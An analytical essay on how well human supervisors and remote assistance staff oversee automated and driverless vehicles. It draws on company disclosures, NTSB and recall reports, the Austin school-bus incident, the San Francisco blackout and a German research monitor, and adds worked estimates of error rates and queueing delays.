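The case against human supervisors relies heavily on crashes, and a crash is by definition an occasion when the driver failed. Drivers also brake for stopped cars that the system has ignored and steer away from lorries that drift into their lane. If $C$ is the number of system failures that end in a crash and $S$ the number that a driver puts right, the driver's miss rate is

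$$m_d = \frac{C}{C+S}.$$

Ten crashes give a miss rate of 10% if drivers also made 90 saves, but 0.1% if they made 9,990. Crash reports give only the number of crashes, $C$, so we can't use them to tell a poor supervisor from an excellent one.

Crashes that drivers prevent are hard to count because they often leave little record. The driver monitoring module in the Ford cars stores its data only after a crash, hard braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking. A driver who notices a stopped car early and changes lanes smoothly triggers none of these. The US reporting rules for Level 2 systems cover crashes but not prevented ones.

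Counting every takeover, on the other hand, would overstate the danger, because most happen for ordinary reasons such as an approaching turn. Uber partly addressed this by giving operators two buttons on the car's tablet when they took over, one marked "Critical" for potentially hazardous situations and another for odd but harmless behaviour. The operator's choice depends on their judgement of what would have happened without the takeover. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the takeover, but the result then depends on how they expect other road users to behave.

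Shortly before the San Antonio crash, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford in the same lane changed lanes just in time to miss the stationary car. If the Ford's driver had done the same, neither driver would have appeared in a crash report.

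## How reliable are remote staff who answer a vehicle's questions?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take the wheel, so its operator employs people in an office to respond when the vehicle requests help. They don't watch one vehicle all day, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that wears down a driver's attention. But they first see each scene when the request arrives, and they usually have to answer within seconds. The best evidence about their reliability comes from company disclosures, one well-documented wrong answer in Austin, Texas, and a power cut in San Francisco that caused many vehicles to request help at once.

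### What happens during a request

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora runs driverless lorries. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote assistant's job with that of a dispatcher who advises a human lorry driver. The other companies describe much the same procedure.

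A vehicle requests help when its software encounters something ambiguous. Motional's letter gives the example of unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area. The vehicle stops, contacts Motional's centre in Las Vegas, and sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Waymo's cars sometimes send a request as an extra check even when they could confidently continue without help.

The companies don't publish exactly what makes a vehicle ask remote staff a question. It might be a low confidence score, a fixed rule about certain scenes or something else, so the cases below are not evidence for or against any particular trigger level.

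Software then assigns the request to an employee. At Waymo, the employee must be certified for that type of question. Questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. Tesla's staff monitor a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them.

The remote employee sees the vehicle's surroundings through its cameras and other sensors. Zoox's staff can also hear audio the vehicle picks up and see its planned next move. Motional's staff have no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin.

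The answer may be a yes or no, approval of the vehicle's plan, or a different path. In Motional's example, the employee might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past the blocked area. Tesla's staff can give more direct commands, such as to move the car a short distance at low speed, reboot a system or unlock the doors.

The vehicle's software checks remote staff's advice against what its sensors show, and may follow, delay or reject it. Waymo describes a car that received a suggested path but waited because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. According to Waymo's letter, the company's cars resolve most of their questions before anyone answers.

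If nobody answers, the vehicle has to stay safe without help. Interiano says an Aurora truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. If remote staff can't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the vehicle.

### Remote driving, delay and staffing

The seven companies differ more in their limits and staffing than in procedure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds several delay figures that the companies supplied after their first replies.

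| Company | Can staff drive remotely? | One-way network delay | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No | Median of 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
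| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Tesla treats remote driving as a last resort, for moving a car stuck in a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets an employee tell a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph with a fixed steering angle. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training.

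Delay matters far more for remote driving than for advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car covers 1.3 metres in that time, in addition to the distance it covers while the remote driver reacts. Tesla's letter gives no delay figure to compare with this.

A car that has stopped to ask a question can tolerate more delay. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the employee needs to look and respond. The network round trip takes about 0.3 seconds with staff in the United States and 0.5 seconds with staff in the Philippines. If an answer takes ten seconds, the employee's response time is a much larger part of the total in both cases. Markey's office correctly objects that the overseas network delay is two-thirds longer. Waymo gave only median network delays,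 so half of its messages take longer.

Only Waymo said how many remote staff it has on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines and must hold a licence valid there. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, but only a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

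Markey's office considers the foreign licences a safety risk because traffic rules vary between countries. The concern is reasonable for questions about right of way but hardly matters for one about a dirty seat.

Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo measures how accurately and how quickly its staff answer, and an employee who makes a mistake must retrain before returning to live requests. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed that Waymo's programme followed the AVSC's best practice. None of the letters gives an error rate, so we can't tell from them whether shorter shifts or stricter training lead to better answers.

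### The missing request rate

All seven companies declined to say how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential. Waymo added that requests per mile have fallen considerably, and that the raw number is a poor measure of its driving system because the car resolves many questions alone.

Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell. If the other kinds of request stayed constant, the total fell by almost nine-tenths. But the total could also have stayed the same while the other kinds became more than nine times as common.

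The request rate helps determine how many wrong answers vehicles receive. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong and a fleet drives 4 million miles a week. If staff answer one request every 100 miles, they give 40 wrong answers a week. If they answer one every 10,000 miles, they give one wrong answer every two and a half weeks. The vehicle will reject some of these answers, and others will be harmless, but estimating the risk still requires the request rate, the error rate and the share of wrong answers that the vehicle rejects.

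### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a wrong answer that the vehicle followed. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus on an undivided road like this one. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

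An empty Waymo car approached the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none hit anyone.

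The preliminary report does not determine a probable cause. It doesn't explain why the employee answered "No" or state what the employee could see, how long the answer took, or what the car's software had determined about the lights and stop arms. It also doesn't establish whether the car would have stayed where it was without a reply.

Markey's office asks whether the employee held a US driving licence and whether network delay had made the picture outdated. Neither seems a likely explanation. The employee worked in Michigan, and the senator is worried about the licences of staff in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second could hardly have hidden signals that were active before the question and after the answer, although a frozen or much older picture could have.

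The car had correctly stopped before it asked for help, and asking made the outcome worse. Under the cost rule for trigger levels, this was a case of a supervisor spoiling a safe plan.

### Why the car's authority did not prevent the mistake

The companies defend remote assistance mainly by saying that the vehicle always keeps control and can refuse bad advice. Zoox says its vehicle would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk. Waymo adds that requests aren't meant to help avoid collisions, because the car does all the real-time driving itself.

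A collision in Santa Monica, California, also in January 2026, fits this description. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a student stepped out between queuing cars near a school. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote employee then called the emergency services, and later told the car to move to the kerb. No remote employee could have responded in time to help with the braking.

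In Austin, too, the car kept control throughout, but this did not prevent the violation. Advice can affect safety even if the employee never steers the car. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. Driving past the bus may also have passed any collision check, because the danger was that a child might step out.

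A car could protect itself better by combining the answer with its own evidence instead of simply accepting it. Let $p$ be the car's estimate, before it asks, that the bus's signals are active, and let $w$ be the chance that an employee's answer is wrong. After the employee answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{p\,w}{p\,w+(1-p)(1-w)}.$$

Suppose remote staff answer wrongly 1 time in 100. If the car had estimated a 60% chance that the signals were active, a "No" from staff lowers that chance to 1.5%. If the car's estimate was 95%, the chance after a "No" is still 16%, and if it was 99%, the chance is 50%.

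Whether the car should then go depends on how bad each mistake would be. If illegally passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should wait unless the chance that the bus is loading is below 0.1%. Even for the car that began at 60%, a single "No" lowers that chance only to 1.5%, so the car should still wait. A second "No" from another employee would lower it to about 0.02%, but only if the two employees' errors were independent. Two people looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake.

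In its account, the NTSB does not explain how Waymo's software weighs an employee's answer. The software might already do something like this while assuming a much lower error rate for staff.

### The recall and the 2026 query

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, but for a different fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains that Waymo's cars are designed not to block priority vehicles such as buses. A software version from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that it was in the way.

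Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. A remote employee gave the Austin car the wrong answer eight weeks later. The recall report doesn't mention remote assistance, and changing how the car treats priority vehicles wouldn't by itself correct an employee's mistake.

In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars in Austin, at least four of them after the update. Waymo said that none had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in the district. The totals alone don't show whether that is true, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

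On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo responded that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

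Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. Those causes could show whether the wrong answer in January was an isolated case. CBS News said in January that NTSB's separate investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so its findings may not appear until early 2027.

### How many requests can 70 people answer?

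A remote employee can also fail by answering too late, and this depends on how many vehicles are asking. Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 23,800 an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, one employee can handle 120 an hour and 70 employees can handle 8,400. One request every 2.8 miles would therefore keep all of them busy all the time:

$$\frac{23{,}800 \text{ miles per hour}}{70 \times 120 \text{ requests per hour}} \approx 2.8 \text{ miles per request}.$$

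The 30 seconds is an assumption. The result is a limit averaged over the whole week, not an estimate of how often the cars send requests. If the cars drive twice as many miles in a busy hour with the same number of staff, the limit becomes one request every 5.7 miles.

A larger fleet would tighten the limit further. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. If Waymo still had 70 employees answering requests and each car drove as far as it does now, one request every 19 miles would keep all of them busy. Waymo says requests grow more slowly than mileage because its software keeps improving, and it can also hire more people.

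Queues form well before requests reach the limit, because they don't arrive at even intervals. Suppose $n$ employees take $s$ seconds per request on average, and requests use a share $\rho$ of their total capacity. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary, the average wait in a standard model of call centres is

$$\text{average wait} = P_{\text{busy}} \times \frac{s}{n\,(1-\rho)},$$

where $P_{\text{busy}}$ is the chance that everyone is busy when a request arrives. The fraction grows quickly as $\rho$ approaches 1.

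| Share of capacity in use | Average wait with 70 employees | Average wait with 7 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 s | 10 s |
| 90% | 1.2 s | 31 s |
| 95% | 4.9 s | 73 s |

A large group copes much better because someone is likely to finish soon. Certifying people for particular tasks reduces this advantage. If only 7 of the 70 staff may answer a certain type of question, those requests can wait half a minute while the other 63 are free. Certification may still be worthwhile if it prevents enough wrong answers.

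The model also assumes that each car's request is independent of the others, but a flood, a parade or a power cut makes many cars send requests at the same time. Suppose 70 employees normally receive 2,100 requests an hour, a quarter of what they can handle, and a power cut raises this to 12,600 an hour for 20 minutes. By the end of the power cut, 1,400 requests are waiting and a new one waits ten minutes. The queue takes another 13 minutes to clear once requests return to normal. Over the whole day, staff would have used only 27% of their capacity.

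### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A sudden spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

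The number of crossings alone doesn't explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 people could have finished the 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. The requests must have arrived very close together, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or gone to a smaller group of employees. Cars may also have sent repeated requests, and cars that got stuck may not be included in the 7,000.

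Waymo paused its service, told its cars to park, and returned them to its depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also planned to revise its emergency procedures and first-responder training.

The new information should reduce requests when staff are busiest. It also removes some human checks in unusual conditions, so its effect on safety depends on how often those checks caught mistakes, a number Waymo's account doesn't include. If the cars were almost always right, the checks mainly caused delay.

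The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered several explanations before Waymo published its own. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, or they might have received advice and rejected all of it. The company might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage would. Waymo confirmed a backlog but didn't say how it ordered the queue.

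The order in which staff answer cars matters because some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is blocking car B, answering B first achieves nothing. A system that treats each car separately can have staff answering cars that can't move while the car causing the jam waits.

Smith also argues that a car that waits like this in a live traffic lane, when a human driver wouldn't, may belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4. SAE International's definition of Level 4 sets no minimum standard for how safe a car's stopped state has to be. Waymo's fallback kept individual cars from driving on without an answer, but many stopped cars can block an ambulance. Companies therefore have to judge whether a fallback is safe for the whole fleet as well as for one car.

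### The dependability cage

Companies keep their trigger conditions private, but one research system shows in detail how a vehicle can call in a remote person when a measurement crosses a threshold. Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany built the "dependability cage", a monitor that runs on the vehicle alongside its driving software. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works on a parcel van.

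The cage makes two checks. It uses the van's speed and steering to calculate a zone ahead that must be free of obstacles, and counts the lidar points inside it. If the count exceeds a set level, the cage treats them as an obstacle. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, and treats the camera as unreliable if the image is too blurry, for example because leaves cover the lens. Either result triggers an emergency stop and alerts a remote safety operator.

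The van has four main modes: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote manual driving and emergency stop. After a stop, the operator looks at the live sensor data and chooses what to do.

If a rubbish bin partly blocks a narrow road, the van can't pass and still keep its safety distance. The operator can switch it to limited autonomous driving, which reduces that distance, and watch while the van passes. The van then asks to return to full autonomous driving, and the operator has to confirm. If someone is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits until they have gone. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks the delivery worker to remove them.

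In the first case, the operator makes the trigger less sensitive for a short time and replaces part of its protection with human attention. The operator must be ready to stop the van, so network delay and missed hazards matter again, as they do in remote driving. The operator also can't watch the rest of the fleet as closely while supervising one van.

The researchers wrote the rules for changing modes as a state machine, which allows only certain changes between a fixed set of modes. A program called a model checker can then search every possible sequence of changes for one that breaks a safety requirement. This can prove that the mode rules are consistent, but not that the lidar will detect a child or that the operator will choose well. The safety argument also relies on the delay between the van and the operator being negligible, but at 20 metres per second, a van travels 6 metres during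 a delay of 0.3 seconds.

Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the system first on a one-eighth-scale model car, then on a full-sized electric van on a test track in Brunswick. The van was harder to monitor because sunlight and the larger number of lidar sensors created false points, so the researchers had to filter the data and adjust the safety zone. They then drove the van towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 metres per second and, in a separate test, covered the camera with a translucent bag. The cage detected the problem in both tests.

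The paper states that the cage requested the emergency stop 1 metre before impact. Taken literally, this would be too late at every speed in the test. Braking at 8 m/s², a van needs 1.6 metres to stop from 5 m/s and 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The figure may instead mean that the van came to rest 1 metre from the object.

The evaluation was qualitative, so it gives no miss rates, false-alarm rates or operator response times. It shows that the chain from sensor to monitor to remote person can work in a few prepared scenes. The paper also mentions HAVOC, a Swedish project in which 15 people tried a simulator for monitoring and controlling heavy vehicles remotely. HAVOC used their feedback to write design guidelines, not to measure how often such operators overlook a hazard.

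### Rules for remote staff

Under a German law passed in 2021, a vehicle without a driver may operate in approved areas if a human technical supervisor can stop it remotely or authorise particular manoeuvres, as Aniculaesei and colleagues explain.

Markey's office reported in spring 2026 that it had found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. However, Zoox operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements, and it says its training also meets California's rules. Nuro says California's motor vehicle department reviews its remote assistants there and adds them to its permits. The AVSC's best practice, which several of the companies cite, is an industry document.

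According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey asked the federal regulator to investigate the companies' practices and said he was preparing legislation. His office's criticisms focus on overseas staff, driving licences, network delay and secrecy about how often vehicles request help. Rules on the first three might reduce some risks, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake in Austin, where the employee was in Michigan and the car had already stopped.

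Disclosure would help more if it covered the quality and speed of the answers as well as the number of requests. Companies already record these sessions and check samples for mistakes. They could publish the share of answers that were wrong, the share of wrong answers that the vehicle followed, and the longest waits for an answer during events such as a blackout.
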